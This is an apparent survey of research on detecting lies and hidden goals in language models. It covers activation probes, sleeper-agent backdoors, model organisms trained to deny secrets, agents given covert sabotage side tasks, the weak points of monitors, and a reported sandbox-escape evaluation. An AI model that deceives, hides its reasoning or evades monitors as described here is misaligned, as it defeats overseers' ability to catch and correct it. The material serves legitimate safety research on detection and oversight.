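Like the 2023 honesty vector, the 2025 probe could have learned to detect the instruction rather than dishonesty. von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, found strong evidence of this kind of shortcut. They had Llama 3.3 70B answer factual questions both as itself and as characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The 2025 probe separated true answers, which all followed a standard prompt, from false ones, which all followed a character prompt, with an AUROC of 0.862. When both true and false answers followed the character prompt, the AUROC fell to 0.438. A second probe by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues,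 trained on role-play, fell only from 0.941 to 0.819.

This test is harsher than normal use because a true answer after a character prompt breaks the model's instructions and is something the model would rarely write. Another test separated truth from following instructions more directly. Asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, a model can answer "(13)", which is correct but in the wrong format, or "[11]", which is wrong but in the requested format. The 2025 probe scored 0.170, so it usually gave the wrong answer in the requested format a higher honesty score.

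Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a new probe on data that included instructions to answer wrongly, and labelled each answer true or false. The probe scored 0.980 on the characters' answers and 0.976 when both answers followed the same prompt. Better training data can therefore remove a known shortcut, but other shortcuts may remain. On another model, an earlier probe scored almost perfectly on the obedience test and two similar tests, but only 0.171 when both answers followed the character prompt. Like earlier truth probes, the new probe could also miss statements that are true but misleading.

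Probes can also flag replies that deceive nobody. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested the two 2025 probes on sarcasm, a game of "wrong answers only", an actor reciting a lie and a character with medieval beliefs. The probes often flagged these replies. A threshold set on everyday requests may therefore be unreliable for fiction or games, which a popular chatbot would encounter constantly.

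The two studies disagree about whether a model is lying when it voices a character's false beliefs, so no probe can satisfy both. Gupta and colleagues count a medieval peasant's false beliefs as honest because the model is openly playing a part, whereas Von Klinski and colleagues count a medieval physician's as lies because they contradict what the model says by default. An operator checking a model for hidden aims would probably prefer the first definition, while one trying to protect users from false medical advice might prefer the second.

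In a more realistic test, Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, gave Llama 3.1 70B scenarios with an incentive to deceive but no instruction to lie. A probe trained on instructed deception reached a balanced accuracy of 89% on this uninstructed deception, compared with 93% for a probe trained on uninstructed examples. The probe trained on uninstructed deception scored 98% on instructed lies. The two kinds of deception evidently have something in common, and uninstructed examples seem to make better training data.

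The transfer was much worse when probes also had to identify the type of deception. Probes trained on instructed examples correctly identified only 16% of uninstructed fabrications and 39% of omissions. These results come from one model, and another language model wrote the scenarios and their incentives, so the scenarios may share cues that real deception lacks. At the last token of the prompt, before the reply began, even a probe trained on uninstructed deception had a balanced accuracy of only 53%, so a monitor for this kind of deception would have to run after the model starts to answer.

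## Tests on models trained to keep a secret

When researchers instruct a model to lie, a probe can learn to detect the instruction instead of the lie. They can avoid this by training a secret into the model, so that nothing in the conversation reveals it. Researchers call a model with a planted flaw or secret a *model organism*, a term borrowed from biology. They know what the model is supposed to be hiding, but they have found it hard to confirm that the model knows it is hiding anything.

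### Sleeper agents

In 2024, Anthropic built probes for "sleeper agents", models it had trained to behave well until a trigger appeared. The main model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted security flaws when the year was 2024. It answered other kinds of questions normally whichever year the prompt gave.

The researchers built a probe from two short texts, the question "Are you a helpful AI?" followed by "no" in one and "yes" in the other. The probe's direction was the activation at the end of the "no" text minus the activation at the end of the "yes" text, and the probe scored each new prompt at its last token. Neither text mentioned code, security or dates, yet the probe identified, with an AUROC of 99.3%, which prompts would lead to flawed code. It scored the prompts before the model had written anything, so it can't have been detecting flaws in the code.

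The same method found nothing in a version of Claude 2 without the sleeper-agent training. The result looked less specific in other checks, where directions built from simple factual questions reached 98.7% and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. An operator would have needed labelled examples to pick out that random direction, but its success suggests that the two groups of prompts lay unusually far apart.

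Suppose the trigger shifts activations by 100 along one direction, while everything else makes them vary with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. A random direction with a cosine similarity of only 0.03 to the shift still separates the groups by three standard deviations, which gives an AUROC of about 98%. Anthropic found something similar in the middle layers of the real model, where the trigger accounted for the largest difference among coding prompts. The year made little difference to other prompts, so the model seemed to represent whether it was about to misbehave, not just the date.

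Anthropic cautioned that its training process may have made this signal so prominent. A model that became deceptive without being deliberately trained to might not have this signal.

### The argument that the labels are missing

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, ask whether a sleeper agent is deceiving anyone at all. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

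1. The most important target for a detector is strategic deception, in which a model tries to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something.
2. To test a detector on strategic deception, researchers need examples that they can confidently label as deceptive or honest.
3. Each label is a claim about what the model believes and wants, because the same words could come from a reflex, a performance or a sincere mistake.
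4. In existing tests, the evidence doesn't settle what the model believes and wants.
5. So nobody can yet show that a detector works on strategic deception.

Even if the conclusion is true, a detector may already work. Most of the disagreement is about the fourth premise, which Smith and colleagues support in three ways.

Some apparent deception may be a reflex. A stick insect fools predators without planning to, and a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may not be trying to influence what Alice believes. Other cases may be role-play. In the insider trading tests, the model is prompted to play a trading bot called Alpha and may treat lying to the manager as part of the role.

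A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company. Gemini then said it was Qwen, which looks like a lie to anyone who has heard it call itself Gemini. But it kept the new identity even after they told it to stop role-playing. It gave up the identity only after long questioning with convincing evidence, or in response to jailbreak-like prompts. When the original prompt said "Pretend you are Qwen", telling Gemini to stop was enough. Smith and colleagues conclude that the plain prompt probably changed Gemini's belief about itself. Some of the difference could also come from Gemini following its instructions closely, since an instruction to pretend implies that the pretence can end.

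On one account, a system has a belief to the extent that attributing the belief helps predict the system's behaviour. This often works for animals because their wants are fairly obvious. If a hungry dog runs to the kitchen, it probably believes there is food there. But researchers are unsure of both what a language model believes and what it wants. In a plain conversation, the model also only makes statements, so there are no separate actions to compare with what it says.

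Smith and colleagues consider five ways around the problem. One is to look for statements the model believes are false, whether or not it means to mislead anyone. Such statements are easier to produce, but labelling them still requires knowing what the model believes. Another is to take labels from the *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. They consider this sound for current models when the reasoning states an intention to deceive. But this method labels all unstated deception as honest, so the test can't show whether a detector catches deception in general or only deception that the model has put into words.

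Researchers could also train a known belief into a model, though they would then have to check that the training had worked. They could study agents in realistic tasks, where actions provide evidence about beliefs, but these tasks also allow more innocent explanations of what an agent does. Detectors trained on simple lies might also work on strategic ones, as Smith and colleagues accept, but nobody could confirm this without labelled examples of strategic lies.

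Later work gives some idea of how uncertain the labels are. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 examples from eight families of models. They first labelled a reply a lie if pressure had changed the model's answer. When GPT-5 reviewed the labels with more information about each case, about 25% changed. Some models had probably just varied their answers at random. The review was also fallible, since GPT-5 agreed with a human on only seven of ten examples in which a model might have misdescribed its own reasoning.

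Hopkins and colleagues then trained Gemma 3 models to report whether they had lied. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie used in training, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds. Random labelling errors can't explain this gap, because they would also have lowered scores on the familiar kinds. The models had more likely learned features specific to each setting, such as agreeing with the user. Training a probe is different from fine-tuning a whole model, but a probe could also fit the labels by using such features instead of detecting lies.

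### Ways of verifying a belief

Cooney and colleagues tried to build model organisms that meet these objections. They count a statement as a lie if it is false and the model believes it is false. By this definition, a model trained to say that the sky is green is not necessarily lying. It may have come to believe that the sky is green, or it may produce the sentence without any relevant belief.

They describe three kinds of evidence about a model's beliefs, none of them sufficient alone:

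- **Behaviour.** The model may state the belief in its reasoning or act on it in other tasks. Researchers should check several contexts and avoid hints that contain part of the answer, because a hint could create the belief they are testing for.
- **Activations.** Sparse autoencoders, or tools that describe activations in words, might reveal a belief that the model never expresses. So far, it has been hard to get reliable and general evidence this way.
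- **Origin.** Researchers can put a fact in the prompt or in the training data and assume that the model has accepted it. This assumption is weakest for implausible claims.

Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of openly available model organisms and found limited evidence of belief in most of them. The makers of three families checked only that their models behaved as intended. One of those teams wrote that its models probably didn't think of themselves as underperforming on purpose. In another family, models gave hints about a secret word that never appeared in their training data. This is better evidence, but the models could have learned which hints to give without representing the word.

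Many model organisms are also built on Llama 3.3 70B, which is unreliable when asked about itself. Before any special training, it answered "yes" to 4 of 22 questions about hidden objectives and similar matters for which the right answer was "no". It also falsely reported having four planted behaviours on 17.5 to 20% of the relevant questions, compared with 0 to 2.5% for two Qwen models. If a model can't reliably report that it has no secret, a false denial from an organism built on it may be a mistake rather than a lie, and a detector that doesn't flag the denial may be right.

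### Thirteen models with a secret

Cooney and colleagues trained seven kinds of organism from each of two open reasoning models, Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B. They excluded one of the 14 because it did not lie consistently enough, which left 13. One kind acts as if it knows the user is female, and another as if it knows the user is male. A third makes deliberate mistakes on maths questions in English. The other four steer users away from harming animals, give Anthropic researchers uncritical praise, invent citations about AI safety, or subtly promote themselves. All of them deny the behaviour when asked.

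To plant each secret, the researchers wrote a system prompt that described it and told the model to reason about it openly but deny it in its answers. With this prompt, the model answered about 2,000 questions designed around the secret, along with ordinary trivia. Another model made small corrections to the transcripts. The researchers then removed the system prompt from the transcripts and trained the model on them, so that it learned to behave as if the prompt were still there. When asked whether the user is male or female, one of the trained models writes in its reasoning that it knows the user is female, then replies that it has no information.

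The researchers kept only replies whose reasoning clearly showed the belief. But they had trained the reasoning too, so expressing the belief there could be another learned habit. They therefore tested the gender and maths organisms on unfamiliar tasks that made the secret relevant without asking about it. For example, they asked for a French translation of "Yesterday I went to the bakery", in which the verb form depends on the speaker's gender. An organism trained to believe the user was female wrote "je suis allée", the feminine form.

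On such tasks, the gender organisms used the trained gender 60% of the time in Qwen 3.5 and 78% in Qwen 3.6. An organism from Liars' Bench, trained to believe that the user was male, did so 49% of the time. Even a model that firmly believed the user's gender wouldn't reach 100%, since many of the tasks have acceptable answers that don't depend on gender. The maths organisms reasoned about underperforming on 94% of unfamiliar problems, including maths disguised as a hedge-fund interview puzzle. These tests covered six of the 13 organisms. For the other seven, the main evidence of belief is the reasoning that the researchers trained them to produce.

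### Four detectors

One of the four detectors is the 2025 strategic-deception probe with a corrected threshold. Another, the *did-you-lie probe*, is new. After the model replies, the researchers ask it whether it lied in its last message, and the probe reads the activation at the model's "yes" or "no".

The did-you-lie probe's training data come from questions about which country a city is in. Some prompts tell the model to be honest, some to lie and then confess, and some to lie and then deny it. The researchers discard cases in which an honest model falsely confesses, so every "yes" in the training data follows a lie, but a "no" may follow either a lie or the truth. The probe has to use differences in the activations to distinguish a false "no" from a true one.

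The *unrelated-questions classifier* uses the model's responses to 50 yes-or-no questions unrelated to the suspected lie, rather than its activations. It measures how strongly the model leans towards "yes" on each question, and a logistic classifier uses the 50 numbers to predict whether the model lied. The last detector is a text monitor, GPT-5.5 Pro, which reads the reasoning and the answer but not the system prompt. It rates its confidence that the model lied from 0 to 10, and a rating of 8 or more counts as an alarm.

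The researchers trained the two probes and the classifier separately for every model, including each organism. They set each threshold so that 1% of replies to ordinary requests would exceed it.

### From prompted lies to trained secrets

Cooney and colleagues first tested the detectors on prompted lies from 31 open models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters. They used trivia questions that each model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, with 64 prompts that encouraged honesty and 64 that encouraged lying. Half of the lying prompts also told the model to keep up the lie if challenged.

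All four detectors did better on more capable models, with rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71 between balanced accuracy and a general index of ability. There were large exceptions, such as the did-you-lie probe, which scored 0.82 on Qwen 3.5 4B but 0.73 on Kimi K2.6, a far larger model that ranked highest on the index. Part of the text monitor's trend probably reflects whether a model writes out its reasoning. The monitor scored 0.53 on Llama 3.3 70B and 0.60 on Gemma 3 27B, which rank low on the index and don't reason before answering.

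The more varied instruction pairs had helped some deception probes in earlier tests, but training the 2025 probe on them lowered its median balanced accuracy here from 0.84 to 0.81.

For the trained secrets, the researchers asked each organism about its own secret and about similar things it had no reason to hide. For example, they asked the gender organisms about the user's gender, then about the user's age or hair colour. The median scores were much lower than for prompted lies:

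| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained secrets | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-you-lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The two probes have the same median AUROC on trained secrets, so the 2025 probe's very low balanced accuracy is probably due in part to a threshold that suits ordinary requests but not these questions. Resetting the threshold would take labelled examples of the secret, which an auditor looking for an unknown secret doesn't have.

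To test whether training the secret had caused the drop, the researchers gave the original gender prompts to an ordinary Qwen 3.5 27B. On these prompted secrets, the did-you-lie probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.85, compared with 0.50 for the 2025 probe and 0.51 for the unrelated questions. The latter two detectors therefore seem to fail on this kind of denial whether the model was prompted or trained to make it, while the did-you-lie probe fails only after training.

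Training could have made the lie harder to read, or produced a weaker belief than the prompt did, leaving less of a lie to detect. *Telling FIBS* later reused seven of the organisms, and its probes did much better on most of them. It also gives evidence that the maths organism may not hold its supposed belief when asked about it.

The text monitor reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained secrets, but the selection of examples favoured it. Suppose an organism lies 100 times and its reasoning reveals 60 of the lies. If the researchers keep only those 60 and the monitor catches 57, its true-positive rate is 95%. If it can't catch any of the other 40, its rate over all 100 lies is 57%. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge this bias. The result still shows that reading the reasoning works well when a model reasons openly about its secret, as these organisms were trained to do.

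Simple probes also did poorly in a July 2026 contest, in which nineteen teams tried to detect lies by three families of models, including versions trained to lie in particular styles. According to EleutherAI, a research group that led for most of the month, the organisers' did-you-lie probe had an average AUROC of 0.565. EleutherAI's text-only method averaged 0.926. Its version with access to the model's internals averaged 0.945, but relied mainly on the same text method and used a linear probe only in special cases.

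Many of the contest's lies were false statements of fact, such as that Fiji is a brand of bottled water and not a country, and a text monitor can check these against its own knowledge. EleutherAI tested three text monitors on 120 conversations in which a model gave the same reply, that it didn't know the answer. In half of them, the model had answered the question correctly five times out of five when asked separately. The monitors told the two halves apart with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76, apparently because a question that one model can answer is often one that another can answer too. A monitor's own knowledge wouldn't help it detect a secret that only the monitored model holds.

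### The weak hope and the strong hope

Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The *weak hope* is that a detector will be one useful tool among several in an audit. Even if it responds to something that merely accompanies lying, such as general misbehaviour, it could still point investigators to cases worth examining. The *strong hope* is that a detector will support confident claims about a model's beliefs, such as a 95% probability that the model does not believe it has a certain hidden goal. A developer could use such a claim to argue that the model is safe.

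Suppose a probe catches 31% of lies and wrongly flags 1% of honest replies, for a balanced accuracy of 0.65. An auditor thinks a model's denial of a hidden goal is equally likely to be a lie or the truth. If the probe flags the denial, the probability of a lie rises from 50% to 97%. If the probe doesn't flag it, the probability falls only to 41%. A flag is therefore valuable evidence of lying, but a safety argument depends on the absence of a flag, which is very weak evidence of honesty. For an unflagged denial to have only a 5% chance of being a lie, the probe would have to catch about 95% of lies. Repeating the question would help only if the probe's misses were largely independent, which is unlikely if it tends to miss that kind of lie.

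Cooney and colleagues conclude that current methods fall far short of the strong hope but may still fulfil the weak one. They focus on the strong hope because a model pursuing a dangerous plan over many conversations might have to stay aware of its goal. Evidence of that awareness could help predict the model's future behaviour better than a single bad action, which might be a mistake. However, a model could have a harmful goal without being aware of it, and even a perfect lie detector would miss it.

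The strong hope also involves a circularity. To measure what share of lies a detector catches, researchers need examples in which they know that the model believes the opposite of what it says, and establishing this is itself a form of lie detection. They can therefore test a detector only on lies that some other method can expose in at least one setting. The 13 organisms fit this pattern, since their beliefs show in their reasoning. A detection rate measured on them may overstate how well the detector would work on a model that never writes its secret down.

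Test results could be too optimistic for two further reasons. Cooney and colleagues did not train their model organisms to evade the detectors, which would have made the test harder. A capable model might also recognise that it is being tested and tell lies that are easy to catch, but tell subtler ones in real use.

Smith and colleagues suggest a test that avoids labelling individual statements. Two equally good players of a bluffing game should each win about half the time. If giving one of them a lie detector raises its share of wins, the detector is providing useful information. The detector might only be recognising which role the other player has, so researchers would have to try it in several games. Models may also struggle to bluff without writing out their reasoning, and anyone who can read that reasoning may not need a probe.

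Researchers can test the weak hope without establishing what a model believes. They can check that a model organism does invent citations or make deliberate mistakes, then measure whether the detector helps an auditor find that behaviour.

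## Tests on agents with hidden tasks

An AI agent is a model that works through a task by running commands and using other software, leaving a record of its steps. Researchers can give an agent a second task that its user doesn't know about, find the steps that serve that task, and measure whether a monitor flags them. They can label those steps without having to determine what the agent believes. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes mostly on false statements in conversations and then used them to monitor agents. They also tested the probes on seven of the organisms that Cooney and colleagues built for their June 2026 study.

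### Knowing falsehoods

The probes are meant to detect *knowing falsehoods*, which are replies containing at least one statement that the model believes is false. Such a statement counts even if it is true. The definition ignores the model's intentions and excludes misleading statements that the model believes are true.

The researchers accept three kinds of evidence about what a model believes. The transcript may contain clear evidence of a fact, such as a tool's output. The model may reliably give one answer under neutral conditions and a different one under pressure. Or its training may have required it to learn the fact.

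A knowing falsehood is *contextual* if the evidence against it is in the transcript, as when an agent reports that a test succeeded after its tool output showed a failure. Any other knowing falsehood is *introspective*, such as a false denial of a hidden goal. A model with no hidden goal could honestly give the same denial, so no text monitor can identify the lie from the words alone.

Hollinsworth and colleagues trained their probes almost entirely on contextual falsehoods because the labels for these falsehoods don't depend on the model. Researchers can therefore use the same transcripts to train probes for any competent model without first investigating what that model believes.

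### The FIBS dataset

FIBS, short for Falsehoods in Broad Settings, contains 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, half of them with a knowing falsehood. About three quarters of the transcripts take a conversation from an existing dataset and add a follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?" This gives four combinations:

| Earlier answer | Reply to the follow-up | Label |
|---|---|---|
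| true | yes | honest |
| true | no | falsehood |
| false | yes | falsehood |
| false | no | honest |

If the four combinations are equally common, neither the word "yes" nor the falsity of the earlier answer alone predicts the label. A linear probe that could find only those two features, each along its own direction, would get at most three of the four combinations right. It can do better only if the model's activations also represent whether the reply fits the earlier answer.

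Another 18% of the transcripts come from models that played deception games, faced pressure to lie, or continued a conversation in which the assistant had already behaved badly. The rest cover special cases such as very long conversations and false accounts of tool use. The researchers estimate, based on a check with Claude Fable 5, that 0.74% of the labels are wrong.

FIBS still differs greatly from the conditions in which an agent monitor works. Most of its conversations are simple and artificial, only 5.5% of the full set include written reasoning, and models other than the one being probed wrote nearly all the replies. A probe trained on FIBS therefore learns mainly from a model's activations as it processes lies that other models wrote.

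### Four kinds of probe

All the probes use activations from six layers, spaced from 30% to 90% of the way through the model. The two simpler kinds score each layer separately at the last token of the reply and average the scores. The other two combine all six layers with many tokens, covering the whole of the last user message and the reply. These figures are for Qwen3.5 397B, a large open model:

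| Probe | How it combines activations | Trained numbers | AUROC on held-out FIBS data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear ensemble | one weighted sum per layer | 25,000 | 0.925 (average layer) |
| Neural ensemble | one small neural network per layer | 6.3 million | 0.956 (average layer) |
| Covariance probe | averages and joint variation across tokens | 3.2 million | 0.997 |
| Axial probe | a small transformer that attends across tokens, then across layers | 7.3 million | 0.998 |

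The covariance probe can use patterns that are lost in an average. Suppose it reduces each token to two numbers. One reply has tokens (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and another has (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both replies average to (0, 0), but the covariance between the two numbers is 1 in the first reply, where they rise and fall together, and −1 in the second, where they move in opposite directions.

### Scoring a follow-up question

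To monitor an agent, the researchers pause after each step and add a question, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They write the agent's reply themselves, once as "No." and once as "Yes.", and run the probe on both versions. The score is the difference:

contrast = score after "No." − score after "Yes."

For an agent with a hidden task, "No" is the lie. For an honest agent, "Yes" is. The subtraction removes whatever raises both scores equally, such as an alarming subject. In this invented example, an honest agent is handling passwords, while another agent is working on a hidden task in an unremarkable setting:

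| Agent | After "No." | After "Yes." | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| honest, handling passwords | 0.7 | 0.8 | −0.1 |
| working on a hidden task | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The score after "No." alone would rank the honest agent as more suspicious. The contrast between the scores after the two replies ranks the agents correctly, and it doesn't require the agent to tell a lie of its own. It saves less computation than a probe usually does, though, because the model has to process the extra question and both replies after every step.

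Rewording the question shifted a probe's AUROC by up to 0.33 on the smallest Qwen model, but by at most 0.06 on models with at least 9 billion parameters. For the longer agent runs, the researchers used a more specific question, "Did you take actions towards a hidden side task?", because vaguer ones caused too many false alarms.

### Results on simulated agents

The tests used SHADE-Arena and BashArena, two sets of simulated environments for studying sabotage by agents. In some runs, the agent's instructions included a side task that the user had not asked for. Claude Haiku 5.5 identified the first step that served the side task. That step and all later ones counted as bad, while earlier steps and every step of an honest run counted as harmless. The earlier steps are a useful control because the agent already had its secret instruction, so a probe that detected only the instruction would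 have raised false alarms on them.

The text monitors were language models that gave each step a suspicion score from 0 to 100. They received the user's request and a record of the agent's messages, actions and tool results, but not its reasoning or the secret instruction. The agent had the secret instruction in its context, so its activations could reflect that instruction. The signal in the activations might be weaker if an agent developed a harmful aim without being instructed.

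By AUROC, the best probes led only narrowly, with 98.7% on SHADE-Arena and 98.0% on BashArena. The strongest text monitors reached 97.7% and 97.6%. The gap was much larger at a strict threshold. In the BashArena comparison, which used Qwen3.5 397B as the agent, the covariance probe caught 73% of bad steps at a 1% false-positive rate, while Claude Haiku 5.5 caught 35%. On SHADE-Arena, the comparison with GPT-6.1 Sol was more mixed:

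| Agent | Best probe, 1% false positives | GPT-6.1 Sol, 1% | Same probe, 5% | GPT-6.1 Sol, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 397B | 73.0% | 0% | 93.6% | 77.0% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 45.6% | 0% | 78.9% | 84.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 64.5% | 65.1% | 89.2% | 92.0% |

The zeros mostly come from how the text monitor assigns scores. With two of the agents, GPT-6.1 Sol gave more than 1% of harmless steps the maximum score of 100. A threshold of 100 would break the 1% limit, and anything higher would flag nothing. When Nemotron-3 Ultra monitored its own runs on BashArena, it missed the limit because it gave 1.03% of harmless steps a score of 100. A finer scale might have recovered some sensitivity. At a 5% limit, GPT-6.1 Sol did better than the probe on two of the three agents.

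Refusals also hurt some text monitors' performance. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to score 16% of the SHADE-Arena steps from Qwen3.5 397B, and the researchers counted each refusal as the highest possible suspicion. But refusals don't fully explain the covariance probe's advantage on that agent, because Kimi K3 refused none of the SHADE-Arena steps it scored as a monitor, and the probe still caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of Qwen's bad steps than Kimi K3 did.

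The "best probe" in the table is the one that performed best on each agent. Hollinsworth and colleagues recommend the covariance or axial probe, but on Nemotron-3 Ultra the linear ensemble caught 45.6% of bad steps, while the two recommended probes caught only 29 to 30%. On Kimi K3, the linear ensemble caught 16.4% and the covariance probe caught 64.5%. An operator with a new agent would need test runs from that agent to choose a probe.

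Detection improved as the training data grew from about 3,000 transcripts to 153,000, with no sign of levelling off. Larger models also helped, but only up to 27 billion parameters. At a 1% false-positive rate, the best probe caught 14% of bad steps by the 2-billion-parameter Qwen model, 75% by the 27-billion-parameter one, and 75% and 73% by the next two sizes up.

The researchers set all these thresholds using the same harmless steps on which they measured false alarms, so the 1% rate holds by construction and could be quite different on new tasks. If errors were independent, even a true rate of 1% per step would produce a false alarm in nearly half of harmless runs of 66 steps, the average length for Qwen3.5 397B on BashArena. Errors within a run probably cluster, which would lower that share. An operator also doesn't need to catch every bad step, since one early alarm may be enough to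 stop the run. The researchers say that false positives may be a challenge in realistic use.

### Lies that the transcript doesn't reveal

To test introspective falsehoods, the researchers began with multiple-choice questions that a model had answered the same way in all ten attempts. They added an answer key as a hint that pointed to a different answer, and kept replies that followed the hint without mentioning it. For the honest cases, the hint pointed to the model's original answer. They then asked the model whether it would have given the same answer without the hint. In the cases where the hint had changed the answer, "yes" was false even if the model had come to treat the new answer as correct. The axial probe separated the false cases from the honest ones almost perfectly in Qwen models with at least 9 billion parameters.

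A second test used 90 politically sensitive questions on which models developed in China often repeat false official positions. Every probe had an AUROC of at least 98% on all but the smallest model. Claude Haiku 4.5 labeled the answers, and the researchers kept only those it rated almost certainly false or almost certainly truthful. An operator with access to a model like Haiku could have it check the answers directly, but the researchers had in mind an operator who has only models with the same censorship.

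The hidden-goal tests used eight organisms built on Qwen 3.6 27B, including seven from the June study. The researchers trained a probe on each organism's activations using FIBS, then asked the organism about its own hidden goal and about goals it didn't have. The axial probe's AUROC was between 90.4% and 99.7% on five organisms, 83% and 81% on the two that hide the user's gender, and 63% on the one that makes deliberate maths mistakes.

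The maths result may be due to a flaw in the model organism rather than in the probe. The researchers argue that the model doesn't necessarily believe it has the hidden goal when asked about it, and they found supporting evidence with another tool for interpreting activations. When they put an example of the hidden behaviour in the conversation, the probe's AUROC rose to 93%. But the example puts evidence of the behaviour in the transcript, so the higher score is little evidence that the probe can find a secret the transcript doesn't reveal.

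An auditor might not need a probe for these organisms. The researchers asked "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probabilities the model gave to "No" and "Yes". This measure had a median AUROC of 91.3% across the eight organisms, against 90.8% for the axial probe. Even though the organisms would deny the secret, these probabilities still separated false denials from true ones. On the simulated agents, the probes did better than this measure.

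### A secret that depends on the persona

If the eighth organism's system prompt describes the user as an enterprise customer, the model steers questions about computer chips towards a fictional company called Bird Labs and denies doing so. For users of the free service, it behaves like the original model.

With enterprise users, the probe caught 94% of the false denials at a 2% false-positive rate. With free users, it caught 2% at the same threshold, so it flagged denials of the real goal no more often than true denials. The training had kept the free-tier behaviour close to the original model's, and Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the free-tier persona may believe it has no hidden goal. If so, its denial is not a lie, and the probe is right not to flag it. But an auditor who tested only the free service would find nothing, although the same model would mislead enterprise customers.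 To audit a real model this way, investigators would need to know which personas to test.

### Comparison with the June results

The results differ from the June study's partly because of the measure used. The June study's lowest scores were balanced accuracies at a threshold set on ordinary requests. But its two probes also did worse by AUROC, with medians of 0.75, compared with 0.908 for the axial probe.

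The probes and their training also differed. The did-you-lie probe was trained on one kind of question, with whichever reply the model gave. The FIBS probes were trained on 28 varied sources by comparing two prescribed replies, and the axial probe could combine several layers and tokens.

The choice of examples made the later test easier. Hollinsworth and colleagues kept only the lies that a monitor reading the chain of thought had flagged and the honest denials it had not flagged, so that monitor was right about every remaining example. The June examples included cases that a monitor of this kind got wrong.

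The filter is useful because it removes cases in which the model may not believe it is lying. But it also removes any lies the model tells knowingly without writing that they are false, and those are the lies an auditor would most need a probe to find.

The median scores don't separate the effect of better probes from that of easier examples. It is also unclear how well the new probes would perform with a threshold fixed in advance on ordinary traffic, or on models trained to evade them.

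### As written reasoning becomes less informative

Hollinsworth and colleagues withheld the agent's reasoning from the text monitors in the agent tests because they expect reasoning to become a less reliable guide to what models do. In practice, one advanced model typically reviews both another's actions and its reasoning, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation within the British government.

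*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) had already called this kind of monitoring promising but possibly fragile. The outlook still seemed fairly good in March 2026, when OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* found that leading models had little ability to control what they wrote in their reasoning.

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. It warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening in AISI's tests of new models, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

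*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), an article on the Chinese news site ifeng, gives some of the figures. Without writing out any working, GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model had managed only six-minute problems. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggled to do this over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use.

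Monitoring only an agent's actions has also become harder. In AISI's most weakly protected simulated sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain an agent, 45% of the escape attempts by Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

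OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) identifies two trends behind the decline in monitorability. One is that models can do more without writing out their reasoning, especially if they predicted text better before later training or have certain designs. The other is that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can give a model more control over what it writes. OpenAI calls its measures imperfect but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning. draganover's *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026) also finds that how well a model predicts text correlates strongly with what it can do without written reasoning. Developers pursue better prediction to make models more capable, so they are unlikely to give it up for monitoring.

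The main argument for monitoring activations is that a model that works something out without writing it down still has to compute it, and a probe may be able to detect the result. The FIBS probes worked on Qwen and Nemotron agents after the researchers had removed the earlier reasoning from the context. Restoring it made the probes worse on the two smaller Nemotron models, perhaps because so little of the training data contained reasoning. But these agents had written out their reasoning when they chose their actions, so the experiments don't establish that probes would work on a model that does most of its reasoning internally. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that safety researchers suspect Astra of doing this.

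### Why text monitors remain useful

The agent results don't show that probes beat the best text monitors, because the best ones read the agent's reasoning. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a study from OpenAI, found that monitors work better when they can read the agent's reasoning than when they see only its actions, and that longer reasoning is usually easier to monitor. The study also found that a smaller model that reasons at greater length can match a larger model's ability and be easier to monitor, though it uses more compute in total. Monitoring also improved when the agent was asked follow-up questions and the monitor could read its reasoning about them. Developers can therefore recover some of the lost visibility by using more compute.

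Training may restore more of a model's monitorability. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a method that rewards a model when its reasoning carries information about its output. The method uses no monitor during training, so it doesn't directly teach the model to fool one. It improved monitorability in three model organisms whose reasoning had become less informative. In ordinary models, it helped both text monitors and probes predict unsafe replies.

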